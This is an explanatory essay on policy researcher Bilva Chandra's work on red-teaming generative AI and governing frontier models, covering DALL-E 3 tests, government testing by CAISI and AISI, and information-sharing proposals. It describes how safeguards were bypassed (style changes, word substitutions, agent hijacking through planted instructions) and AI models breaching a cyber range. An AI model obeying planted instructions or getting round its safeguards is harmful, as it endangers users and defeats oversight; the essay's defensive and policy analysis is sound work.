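# Bilva Chandra on Red-Teaming Generative AI and Governing Frontier Models for Security

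## Bilva Chandra's work and the meaning of red-teaming

Bilva Chandra is an AI policy researcher who works on the harm people can do with generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. AI companies took it up for generative models in the early 2020s, and by late 2023 the US government had written it into policy. Chandra has worked both at a company that built such models and at the agency that the government asked to develop standards for them. Her published remarks on red-teaming are few and come from work on fake images.

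### Career

Chandra holds a master's degree in security studies. At LinkedIn, she led work on disinformation, election integrity and influence operations, which are organized attempts, often by a state, to sway opinion through fake accounts and planted stories. She also led product safety at OpenAI for DALL-E, a model that generates images from text. From there she went to RAND, a US research organization that advises on public policy, as a Technology and Security Policy fellow. The fellowship ended in December 2023 and she became senior AI policy adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to the author's note in Chandra's *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity* (2024). NIST is the part of the Department of Commerce that works on measurement and helps develop technical standards, which it has no power to enforce.

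While in government, she led synthetic media work at the US AI Safety Institute, the body within NIST that tests the most capable AI models, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. She has since returned to industry. The International Journalism Festival's speaker profile, *Bilva Chandra*, lists her as head of responsibility research at Google DeepMind for frontier multimodal models, which handle several media, such as text, pictures and video. The profile is undated but mentions Genie 3, a model that generates explorable virtual worlds, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, so it presumably dates from then or later. In her free time, she is a fellow at the AI & Democracy Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes citizens' assemblies and similar ways to make decisions about AI.

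Much of this work concerned people who use a platform or model to deceive or abuse others. Someone with that background might well approach AI by thinking about adversaries first, though this is an inference from Chandra's CV.

### The public record

Chandra has four publications, one of which she wrote alone. None of them is about red-teaming or frontier models.

The RAND paper on AI-generated images is the only one Chandra wrote alone, so it is the best evidence of what she herself thinks. She published it on March 13, 2024, about three months after her fellowship ended, but she wrote it as a RAND fellow, so it does not represent the views of NIST or OpenAI. Most of it concerns provenance, meaning secured information attached to a piece of content that records its origin and later changes. She discusses red-teaming in one passage, where she reports that testers of DALL-E 3 found ways around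 its protections. Her source is OpenAI's system card, a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards, and she describes no tests of her own. She uses the red-teaming results as evidence that a safeguard can be bypassed, but the passage does not define red-teaming or discuss who should do it.

A month later, Chandra published *Generative Artificial Intelligence Threats to Information Integrity and Potential Policy Responses*, a 24-page review, with Todd Helmus of RAND (Helmus and Chandra, 2024). According to the catalogue abstract, the review offers "tangible and detailed" solutions. Helmus and Chandra write in the opening pages that they avoid specific recommendations and try to summarize the strengths and limits of the main proposals, which is a more accurate description. The review is therefore evidence of which policy options Chandra had weighed and which objections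 she knew of, but not of which option she would choose. Because she co-wrote it, we also cannot be certain that any particular sentence is hers.

*The 2024 U.S. Election, Trust, and Technology* (Posard, Helmus and colleagues, 2024), also published in April 2024, lists her last of four authors. It shows her continuing the election work she had done at LinkedIn, but it is weak evidence for anything else.

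NIST's publication record lists Chandra first of six authors on *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (Chandra, Dunietz et al., 2024), a survey of technical methods for labeling and tracing AI-made content published that November. NIST also names her first of ten people in the report's acknowledgments, which are not in alphabetical order, and this suggests she had a leading part in the work. But the report states NIST's position, so it doesn't show what Chandra would have written on her own.

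The festival profile lists no session, and no recording or transcript of a talk, podcast or interview with Chandra has been found. Her own available statements on red-teaming amount to a few sentences about one image generator, so any fuller account of her views on the subject is partly reconstruction.

### Where the term comes from

Chandra uses the word "red-teamers" without explaining it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the fullest history. The idea of appointing someone to think like the enemy goes back hundreds of years in warfare and religion, but the name is newer. By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for the people who modeled the Soviet Union's behavior and "blue team" for those who represented the United States.

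Computer security borrowed the term and kept its focus on an adversary. A red team there works out who might attack a system, what they want and what they are able to do, then examines the system from their perspective. Feffer and colleagues distinguish this from penetration testing, in which hired experts simply look for vulnerabilities in a computer system. The two differ in emphasis, since a penetration tester may stop at finding a vulnerability, while a red team also considers who would exploit it and what they would be after.

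Generative AI changed what counts as an attack, because a cleverly worded request can make an image generator produce a harmful picture without anyone breaking into the system. *What is Red Teaming?*, published in 2023 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, accordingly defines red-teaming broadly. The definition covers any organized attempt to find out what harm a model or product can do or produce. It also includes "infrastructural threats", which keeps a link to cybersecurity, since the Forum wants testers to examine data, infrastructure and applications as well as the model's output. In the Forum's account, testers find a problem, other staff measure how common it is and add a safeguard, and then the tests run again.

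President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI officially defined red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find weak points in an AI system, often in collaboration with the developer and under controlled conditions. Dedicated teams would use adversarial methods to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior, limitations and risks of misuse. The order mentioned red-teaming eight times and directed the Department of Commerce and other agencies to write guidelines that would enable developers to carry it out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

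Both definitions are much broader than the original idea. A model can produce discriminatory output without an adversary, and "limitations" could mean almost anything. Feffer and colleagues found the order's wording "strikingly vague" because it didn't specify which flaws a red team should catch, who besides the developer should take part, or what should happen to the results. They compared six red-teaming exercises run by developers and others and found no common practice. Some exercises had a narrow target, such as risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behavior in general. Testers ranged from handpicked specialists to crowds of paid online workers or event visitors.

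Sometimes a language model did the red-teaming. To test its chatbot Gopher, DeepMind had another model write questions that an automated scorer rated as likely to provoke a harmful reply. Gopher answered them, and the scorer identified the harmful answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, about 500,000 questions drew offensive responses. This still fits the definition of red-teaming, since the aim was to make Gopher fail and learn how it failed.

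### What red-teaming is not

People often run red-teaming together with benchmark evaluation, auditing and content moderation.

A benchmark is a fixed test that yields a score. For example, an evaluator might give ten models the same thousand risky requests and compare how often each gives a harmful answer. A red team improvises and finds examples of failure, but these reveal little about how often the failure happens. In a case study published by the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft's testers used examples from their weekly red-teaming sessions to build larger test sets, and did not regard the sessions as a replacement for measurement at scale. Anthropic's early red-teaming of its Claude model also produced material for further testing. It recorded 38,961 attacks, and according to Feffer and colleagues, the full set was made public to help others test their own models.

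An audit checks a developer against a standard or a promise. An auditor might ask for records showing whether a company filtered sexual images out of its training data. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may reduce how much people share about possible weaknesses. This is probably because engineers are more willing to show a weakness to a colleague who wants to fix it than to an auditor who will count it against them.

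Content moderation is the daily work of blocking bad requests and results in a product that people are already using. It is one of the safeguards against harmful output, along with filtering training data and training models to refuse. Chandra gives the example of Bing's image generator, which ran on DALL-E 3 and refused prompts with the words "twin towers" to prevent harmful pictures of the September 11 attacks. Red-teaming is one way to find out whether moderation works. In this case, a red team would try to get the pictures without using the blocked words. Chandra lists substitutions of this sort, such as asking for "red liquid" where the filter would catch "blood".

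### Who tests, and what they test

Internal testing is done by the developer's own staff, and external testing by people outside the developer, whether hired experts, independent researchers or a government body. The distinction is not always clear. In late 2022, more than 20 Microsoft specialists in law, security, engineering and other fields probed OpenAI's language model GPT-4 before Microsoft had added any protections. This test was external for OpenAI, but Microsoft planned to use the model commercially. Later, more than 50 Microsoft specialists tested Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, with protections in place. That test was internal because Bing Chat was Microsoft's own product.

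Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to education and law, to test early versions of GPT-4. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months of 2023 with biosecurity experts, who tried to find out whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. The company taught them how to jailbreak the model, or word requests to get past its safeguards, and gave them an interface without the usual monitoring. All of these testers came from outside the companies, but they were not necessarily independent. In the accounts that the Frontier Model Forum collected, OpenAI chose both the testers and the areas of risk, and Anthropic worked out with its experts which threats to look for.

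A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is not one now. The 2023 order used a different phrase, "dual-use foundation models", for an overlapping group. DALL-E and its rivals are not frontier models because they only make pictures. Chandra's one solo paper is about these image generators. Her argument there that filters cannot keep up with inventive users may also hold for general-purpose models, but she did not extend it to them in that paper. Her title at DeepMind suggests that the gap between image generators and frontier models has narrowed since, as the leading labs now apply "frontier" to models that work across several media.

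### Safety and security

Safety, in the narrow sense, concerns unintended harm from a system, while security concerns deliberate adversaries. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes three kinds of problems that help separate the two. AI systems can misbehave badly with no adversary present. Attackers can craft input that makes a system do what they want, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an AI assistant will read. Attackers can also misuse a working system as a tool, for instance to produce misleading or dangerous content. Misbehavior without an adversary is plainly a safety problem, and crafted input is plainly a security problem. People classify misuse as either one, depending on where they trained.

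In current practice, red-teaming covers both safety and security. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's red team, which had by then tested more than 100 products, as probing both. It adds that many questions about how to run such tests remain open.

A security approach to governance starts with who will misuse, attack or steal a model, and bases the rules on those threats. Chandra mostly writes about "safety" instead. Her "safety harms" include disinformation, extremist propaganda and sexual images of real people made without their consent, which she links to "malicious actors" and "malign" prompts. Under the same heading, she includes the finding that Midjourney mainly drew a man in a sombrero when asked for a "Mexican person", even though nobody had acted maliciously. Chandra therefore often uses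 "safety" for what a security specialist would call misuse, and only her examples show whether she means misuse or harm that occurs without malice.

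## What red-teaming can show, and who should do it

Chandra's few sentences on red-teaming all draw on one set of tests of DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in October 2023. The model is now out of date, but OpenAI published enough figures about it to check how far her conclusions follow from the tests.

### The DALL-E 3 tests

Staff and outsiders red-teamed DALL·E 3 at several points in its development, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI thanks 16 testers by name, but not Chandra. It is unclear whether she took part, because OpenAI names none of its own staff and she may already have left for RAND by then.

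Testers tried the model on requests involving weapons, disinformation, sexual images and social bias. They sent some requests directly to the model through a programming interface and others through ChatGPT, where GPT-4 rewrote each request before passing it on. The safeguards differed between the two routes. OpenAI described red-teaming as a way to explore what the model could do. It was "not intended to be a comprehensive assessment of all possible risks", nor was it meant to settle whether the safeguards had dealt with those risks.

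Chandra cites three failures from the card. DALL-E 3 refused many requests for misleading, realistic pictures, but testers could get past the refusals by asking for a different style. It could make realistic images of events that never happened, including political ones. It would also depict public figures if the user hinted at who they were without naming them.

The testers also had some reassuring results, which Chandra leaves out. DALL-E 3 was bad at forging official documents, and other software did it better. Its diagrams of weapons and chemicals were wrong, so the testers saw little risk in them.

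OpenAI then tried to reduce images of public figures by adding refusals, a longer list of blocked names, automatic rewriting of prompts, and a classifier that checks each finished picture and can block it. To test these measures, it had GPT-4 write 500 prompts that asked for public figures. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from an early version of DALL-E 3 and in none from the release version. OpenAI reported no such measurement for the other two failures, only that it was developing ways to flag realistic images for review and to trace pictures back to the model. Chandra reports all three failures accurately, but she doesn't mention that OpenAI had largely fixed the one involving public figures.

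### From three failures to training data

In her paper, Chandra uses the failures as one step in a longer argument about where safety work should happen. She starts with filters, such as blocklists and classifiers. She writes that they were never built to infer context, and that trying to make them do it is "practically an impossible task" because there are endless ways to reword a blocked request.

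OpenAI's testers found the same weakness, but OpenAI concluded instead that it should add more layers of filtering. A prompt filter may miss a harmless phrase that will produce a bloody picture, while an image filter might catch the picture itself. OpenAI tested its classifier for sexual images on 64 hard cases, many of which had only a small offensive area. The first version caught one of them (1.6%), while the final version caught 50 (78.1%) and missed 14.

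Her claim about context is also out of date, and "impossible" now looks too strong. OpenAI has since built safeguards for GPT-6 Astra that use context from more than one conversation. In the company's tests of attempts to jailbreak the model for hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve.

Her second premise is that a model can combine harmless concepts into something harmful. A model trained on beach photographs and ordinary pictures of children may be able to produce abusive images of children, even if its developer removed all pornography from the training data. The developer could rule this out only by removing the harmless pictures too, which would make the product worse.

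Chandra also argues that there is "no foolproof way to make these models entirely safe for use". Filters miss some harmful content, training data carries its own risks, and anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. She concludes that developers have to put safety first throughout development, starting with the training data. If they rely mostly on moderation, harmful images will probably get through.

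The last step is weaker than it looks, because her own example shows that filtering the training data also fails. The beach photographs would pass any sensible filter. Her premises support the view that developers should do the early work in addition to moderation, so that a request that gets past moderation reaches a model that has learned less of the harmful material. This argument is strongest for open models, because a user can delete a classifier that sits outside the model, but teaching the model something it never learned takes more effort. It is still possible, and Chandra notes that people have made harmful content at scale by further training open image models.

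Filtering has a drawback that Chandra does not discuss. OpenAI found that its broad filters for sexual images removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. For DALL-E 3, it loosened those filters and added narrower ones for the worst material, which presumably left more for the later safeguards to catch.

Because safeguards have limits, Chandra turns to provenance rather than more testing, so that people can at least find out where a picture came from. She admits that provenance isn't foolproof either, because most social media platforms strip this information from images users post.

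### Why a clean result proves little

Red-teaming can find failures but cannot prove that there are none, because no team can test an endless list of possible attacks. Chandra does not state this conclusion, but it can be inferred from her claims that there are endless ways to reword a request and that no method makes these models entirely safe.

A clean test result rules out little. Suppose testers draw 300 prompts at random from everything users might send, and none produces a harmful image. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^300, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but they cannot rule out anything lower. A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million prompts. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would need to test about three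 million prompts without a failure.

Attackers also don't choose their prompts at random. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal and will usually need fewer tries than a clumsy one. But even a clumsy attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent.

Something similar happened with DALL-E 3, which produced no public figures from 500 prompts written by GPT-4. Even a random sample of that size would only show that the rate was below about 0.6%, and these prompts were not a random sample. OpenAI also tried 500 prompts from early users that it already knew were likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% did, with all the new safeguards in place. OpenAI called these prompts adversarial, but they came from ordinary use during a trial. Someone determined to beat the filters would probably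 have succeeded more often.

A failure that testers do find is much stronger evidence, because one success is enough to show that a safeguard can be beaten.

### Staff or outsiders

Chandra has made no known public statement on whether a developer's own staff or outsiders should do the red-teaming. The closest proposals in her RAND paper are about other topics. The first would have companies test draft provenance standards internally, in collaboration with NIST, which would judge from the results whether the standards worked. The second would require large online platforms to give access to vetted outside researchers. In both, the company provides access and someone else judges. She may well favor the same split for red-teaming, but that is a guess.

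The usual argument for internal testing is that staff have more access. They can try a model before it is announced, look at its training data and change what they don't like. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study by Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, found that red-teaming can do more good while a system is still in development, according to a summary by the MacArthur Foundation. This fits Chandra's view that safety work should start early, and it favors internal testers because they are there from the start.

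But a developer can choose to give outsiders the same access. In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the company's internal rules on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitored for dangerous requests. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could continue.

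AISI looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its product settings, its enforcement and the training of its classifiers in response.

All this access helped the testers find weaknesses, but it makes their results a poor way to estimate how often criminals would find them. Real attackers don't get to read a monitor's reasoning, and OpenAI points out that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without such help.

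Outsiders can also bring expertise that a developer lacks. In July 2025, a team from CAISI, the US counterpart, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. At first the team thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. Then it combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that the AI follows as if they came from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The attack required knowledge of both ordinary software security and AI, and OpenAI's own testing had not found it.

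A government tester can also compare companies. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems, while a developer's staff mostly know their own.

Independence is the best reason to use outside testers, but it is also the weakest part of these arrangements. Staff who find a serious flaw the week before a launch have to bring bad news to the people who pay them. CAISI and AISI don't have that problem, but OpenAI gave them access voluntarily and decided how much to give. OpenAI also wrote the account of the tests. In it, OpenAI reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger and adds that, by the end, universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated methods, but it doesn't say how many such attacks still worked.

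Confidentiality is a reason to have staff do the red-teaming. Every outsider who sees an unfixed flaw or a model without protections is another person who could leak it, and in biology the test material may itself be dangerous. But a company can also use secrecy to hide problems. One compromise is to let outsiders test under strict terms and publish their findings after the flaws are fixed, though this leaves open how much they should share and with whom.

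Red-teaming needs both a developer's own staff and outsiders. Staff are better able to test early and often, because they can act on what they find. Outsiders are most useful for attacks that require specialist knowledge and for results that the public cannot check for itself.

### What AISI's 2026 test shows

On December 1, 2026, AISI published its own account of a more dramatic test. The test used a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional research company, built for practicing attacks. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and deliberately left no way in. The AI models were in a sense the red team, since they had to take control of the company's research systems without human help.

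GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April.

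The test conditions limit what these results show. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged" (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Zorz (2026) lists the other conditions in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

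The router mistake is probably the most serious of these, because it let the models skip a stage of the attack. But AISI noted that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. Twelve successes out of 12 are fairly strong evidence about the setup AISI used. By the same arithmetic as before, the true success rate in that setup is at least 78%, at 95% confidence.

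That doesn't mean the models can break into anything. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the older model on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones.

Results like these also go out of date quickly. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's previous network test, which AISI estimated would take human experts 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's reports on the two tests were only eight months apart.

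Zero Energy measured what the models can do without safeguards. How dangerous they are in public use depends on whether the safeguards work, which red-teaming cannot fully confirm.

### Is it security theater?

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as a solution to every risk comes close to security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They accept that companies may use red-teaming well internally. They object to the public claims, because a company can announce that it red-teamed a model without outsiders knowing which risks the testing ruled out.

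This criticism partly applies to OpenAI's account of DALL-E 3. The company named testers, listed the kinds of harm they looked for and described how it fixed one problem they found, with figures. For the other two failures, it didn't report how many attempts the testers made or how often they succeeded, so readers can't tell how reliably those bypasses worked.

This gap is also a problem for Chandra, because her warning that harmful images will slip past moderation is partly about how many will, and three examples can't show that. OpenAI wrote in the same card that it had seen no large-scale use of the previous model, DALL-E 2, for disinformation over the past year. Chandra's examples of harm at scale mostly involve open models whose safeguards users had removed, so they are weak evidence of how well moderation works when it is in place.

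The criticism that red-teaming is theater does not affect Chandra's main use of the tests. Vague methods matter when a company cites red-teaming to reassure people, but a successful bypass still shows that the safeguards can be bypassed.

CAISI's 2025 test is a better reply to the critics because it found a real vulnerability, which OpenAI then fixed. It is still only a partial reply, because the fix stopped one attack and users can't tell from it how many others remain.

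Microsoft's red team has reached a similar view. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that securing AI systems will never be complete. They also conclude that attackers often don't need sophisticated methods, which fits Chandra's point about simple rewording. They recommend automation to broaden testing but insist that human judgment remains crucial. Automation helps with the 300-prompt problem because a program can send millions of prompts, but it will mostly try the kinds of attack that somebody thought to give it.

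The Microsoft team borrows from computer security the idea that defenders should aim to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. This is a more useful standard than "foolproof", which no safeguard can meet. It also means a red team should report how much effort a successful attack took, because that matters as much as the success itself. OpenAI's account of the AISI tests includes some evidence of this kind. By the end, developing a universal attack set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

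But the cost of an attack can fall quickly. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent itself, and a little over a year later GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hardened network for $168. The next model may make an expensive attack cheap, so developers need to repeat red-team tests of their safeguards even if they haven't changed the product.

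## The case for information sharing and security-focused rules

Chandra's March 2024 paper on AI-generated images contains most of the premises needed to argue for governing frontier models for security, with deliberate adversaries in mind. She has not made that argument in any known essay or talk, so the version below is a reconstruction. She applied these premises to images and may not accept extending them to frontier models.

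### The argument

Chandra points out that adversaries adapt to detectors, programs that estimate whether AI made a picture. She calls detection and evasion a "cat-and-mouse game", long familiar in cybersecurity, in which detectors must keep improving because adversaries and their tools do too. One of her examples is AI or Not, a detector that the investigative group Bellingcat tested in 2023. It was quite accurate on most pictures but significantly worse on AI-made ones that were both photorealistic and compressed. Social media platforms generally compress every picture users upload, so an adversary might beat the detector just by posting a realistic fake. RAND's *Taking the Measure of AI and National Security* (2023) describes a similar contest between offense and defense over language models such as GPT-4.

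Open models make defenders' work harder because developers can't recall them after release. After the image generator Stable Diffusion was released openly in 2022, a large online group called Unstable Diffusion ran it with weaker safeguards to make sexual content. Chandra also cites CivitAI, a site with thousands of models, where she says users could generate pornography and synthetic images of child abuse. She acknowledges the argument that open access lets more researchers improve a model and its safety. But checks on an open model have to happen before release to do much good.

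Chandra's remaining premise is that voluntary commitments are "not enough to hold private entities accountable". AI companies made these commitments to the White House in 2023, with no law to enforce them. She credits the commitments with better cooperation, more information sharing and room for policies to evolve, but writes that without common standards and transparency reporting, policy on fake images will be "a toothless endeavor".

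If these premises hold, defenders need to hear about new attacks quickly, and someone must be able to demand the information from a company unwilling to share it. The premises apply fairly well to frontier models. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes private-sector governance of frontier AI as consisting mostly of voluntary frameworks. One of its examples comes from Google DeepMind, where Chandra now works.

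The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected risk management for frontier AI to resemble cybersecurity (CNAS, 2023). Developers would need a "security mindset", plans for responding to incidents, and safeguards designed in from the start. This last requirement is close to Chandra's view that safety work should begin with the training data.

Events since 2024 have strengthened the argument. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino note that Anthropic judged the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly shown similar abilities. Withholding a model protects the public only until a less cautious competitor builds one with similar abilities.

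### Sharing hashes of abusive images

Technology companies already share information about some kinds of abuse through databases of hashes, which are short codes computed from files. A cryptographic hash finds exact copies of a picture, because any change to the file changes the code. A perceptual hash can also find similar pictures, such as a resized copy. Chandra describes two nonprofits that run these databases with technology companies. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children holds hashes of confirmed child sexual abuse material, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism holds hashes of terrorist content.

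Suppose reviewers confirm that a picture found on one platform is abusive. The platform adds the picture's hash to the database. A second platform computes the hash of each new upload and blocks the upload if its hash is in the database. The platforms don't have to send each other the picture, and someone who stole a list of cryptographic hashes couldn't turn them back into pictures.

Chandra thinks this works for content that clearly belongs to a category of abuse, but is less practical for other harms. Someone has to find a picture before anyone can hash it, and the method does not scale well. Adversaries can alter pictures to avoid a match, and human reviewers may disagree about what belongs in the database. Image generators probably worsen the delay in finding and hashing pictures, since each new picture starts without a hash in the database.

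### What labs could share about red-teaming

AI labs would have to share the method behind a prompt that beat their safeguards, because sharing only its hash would not work well. An attacker would only have to change a word to avoid a match. Even a perceptual hash would struggle with Chandra's example of "red liquid" for blood, because the two terms have no words in common.

OpenAI, for example, published a brief account of how testers could get past DALL-E 3's refusals by asking for a different style. Other developers could try the same trick on their own image generators within minutes, but anyone who wanted to make fake pictures could try it just as quickly.

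A more useful report would also give the model version, the safeguards that were on, the access the testers had, the number of attempts and successes, and whether the fix held up. Without these details, another lab can't tell a rare failure from a routine one. Reports are hard to compare now. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* lists the format of testers' final reports among the things OpenAI decides for its external campaigns, and other labs presumably choose their own formats. A common format would also help labs turn findings into tests. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, list new safety measurements among the benefits of red-teaming, and a measurement developed by one lab could save another from having to develop its own.

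Who receives the information matters as much as what it contains. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaw that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but the fix did not protect any rival agent with a similar weakness, so other labs might need to know about such flaws. A government tester such as CAISI could receive reports from every lab, notice that several products share a flaw and warn the affected companies without naming the source. The public needs less detail, mainly enough to judge whether a company's safety claims are true.

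Companies object that such reports would expose trade secrets. That concern is fair for some material, such as the internal rules and monitors that OpenAI showed the UK institute, but a description of an attack usually reveals much less about how a company built its model. The company could give the technical details to the government in confidence and publish a short account later.

Leaks are a more serious objection. Anyone who obtains a stolen description of an attack can use it, whereas a stolen hash is nearly useless. A central collection of attacks that still work would also be an obvious target for spies. Biology is the hardest case, but labs could keep dangerous test material in-house and report only the type of weakness and how much effort the attack took.

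A common compromise in computer security is to tell the developer about a flaw first and the public after the fix. This works less well for AI, because a developer may fix one version of an attack while others still work, and nobody can force a fix on people who have already downloaded an open model. Publishing a way around an open model's safeguards could help attackers for as long as people use the old copies, although attackers can often remove the safeguards anyway.

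Reporting could also discourage testing. A lab that tests thoroughly will find more failures and may look worse than a lab that barely tests. Feffer and colleagues repeat a similar warning about treating red-teaming as an audit. Requiring labs to report how much they tested, as well as what they found, would reduce the problem but probably not remove it.

Labs have shared some results voluntarily. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a paper that the agency published with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several frontier labs. The paper used data from a public contest to attack AI agents. This shows that competitors can cooperate on attack data, but a public contest is an easy case and provides little evidence of whether a lab would volunteer an embarrassing flaw that its own staff found. As OpenAI described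 them, the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit call on them to share information about their measures to reduce risk, which a company can do without disclosing how often those measures fail.

### Chandra's proposals

The proposals in Chandra's March 2024 paper would give the government more ways to get information and act on it. They concern fake images, but several could apply to frontier models with some changes.

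Chandra wants NIST to lead work on standards for provenance and watermarking, which means changing content so that people or software can tell where it came from. She considers NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk too vague for this. A standard might define a robust watermark as a digital signature that shows signs of tampering and that users can't easily crop out. Companies would test draft standards in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial that financial regulators have used for new technology. For example, a company might add the draft watermark to its image generator, edit and compress the results, and tell NIST how many watermarks survived. Congress would then write the finished standards into law, especially for large developers that had already made voluntary commitments. The government would also adopt them for its own content, which she expects to be politically easier.

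A watermark standard applies only to images and other media, so it would do nothing about a model that helps someone break into a network. The sandbox could still be useful for frontier models, because labs and NIST could use it to check whether a proposed test of safeguards gives consistent results.

Chandra also proposes a working group of government, industry and civil society, which the Department of Commerce would set up with NIST. Members would look for emerging risks, share what companies were learning about provenance and detection, and help the government write enforceable standards. The proposal could extend to frontier models with little change, but the group would be a poor place to share attacks that still work, because so many people would see them.

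Her proposal for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is stronger. In November 2023, the commission authorized its staff for ten years to issue civil investigative demands, which are legally binding orders for documents, information and testimony, about AI products and services. Chandra wants the FTC to use them to study harm from image generators and to penalize businesses that profit directly from that harm, such as sellers of nonconsensual AI pornography. Because the authority covers AI products in general, the FTC could also demand a frontier lab's red-team records if they were relevant to a consumer protection case. The investigations are not public, which partly addresses the worry about trade secrets. But consumer law is poorly suited to risks such as a foreign government stealing a model, and investigations often begin after the harm has occurred.

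Chandra would use the same powers against harmful open-source image tools. This could be costly for developers of open models if the FTC defined "harmful" loosely. It is reasonable to ask a company that sells abusive pictures to pay for the harm, but a volunteer who maintains a general-purpose tool may have neither the money nor any control over its users. Her focus on businesses that profit directly is a sensible limit, and applying this approach to frontier models would require a similar one.

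Finally, she wants Congress to require very large online platforms to publish reports twice a year. The reports would cover how many harmful AI images spread, how many the platform took down, and what kinds of harm they involved. They would also cover how many users engaged with confirmed AI disinformation, how much of it was political, and where it came from. Platforms already publish their own reports, but without a common standard for what goes in them.

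Her own account of detection raises a problem for this proposal. A platform can count only the AI images it recognizes, so one with a bad detector could report fewer harmful images than one with a good detector. Platforms would therefore need to explain how they searched for the images. The same would apply if frontier labs made similar reports, which might cover jailbreaks, blocked requests and banned accounts. Those reports would extend Chandra's proposal, which covers what people post on platforms and would miss most of what they ask chatbots in private.

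The April 2024 review by Helmus and Chandra covers a broader range of policies but recommends none in particular. The options include social media reforms and media literacy, according to RAND's newsletter.

### RAND's four approaches

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), which Chandra did not write, examined seven sets of US security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew on interviews with experts. It concluded that such rules need a capable institution to run them, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. It then compared four approaches to governing the security of frontier AI.

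| Approach | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Department of Commerce inspects high-risk developers and can penalize or suspend them | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers pass security audits in order to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
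| Industry certification | An industry-led body certifies developers that pass an audit and can withdraw the certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices, and the government helps with standards, intelligence and testing | Low | Low | Low |

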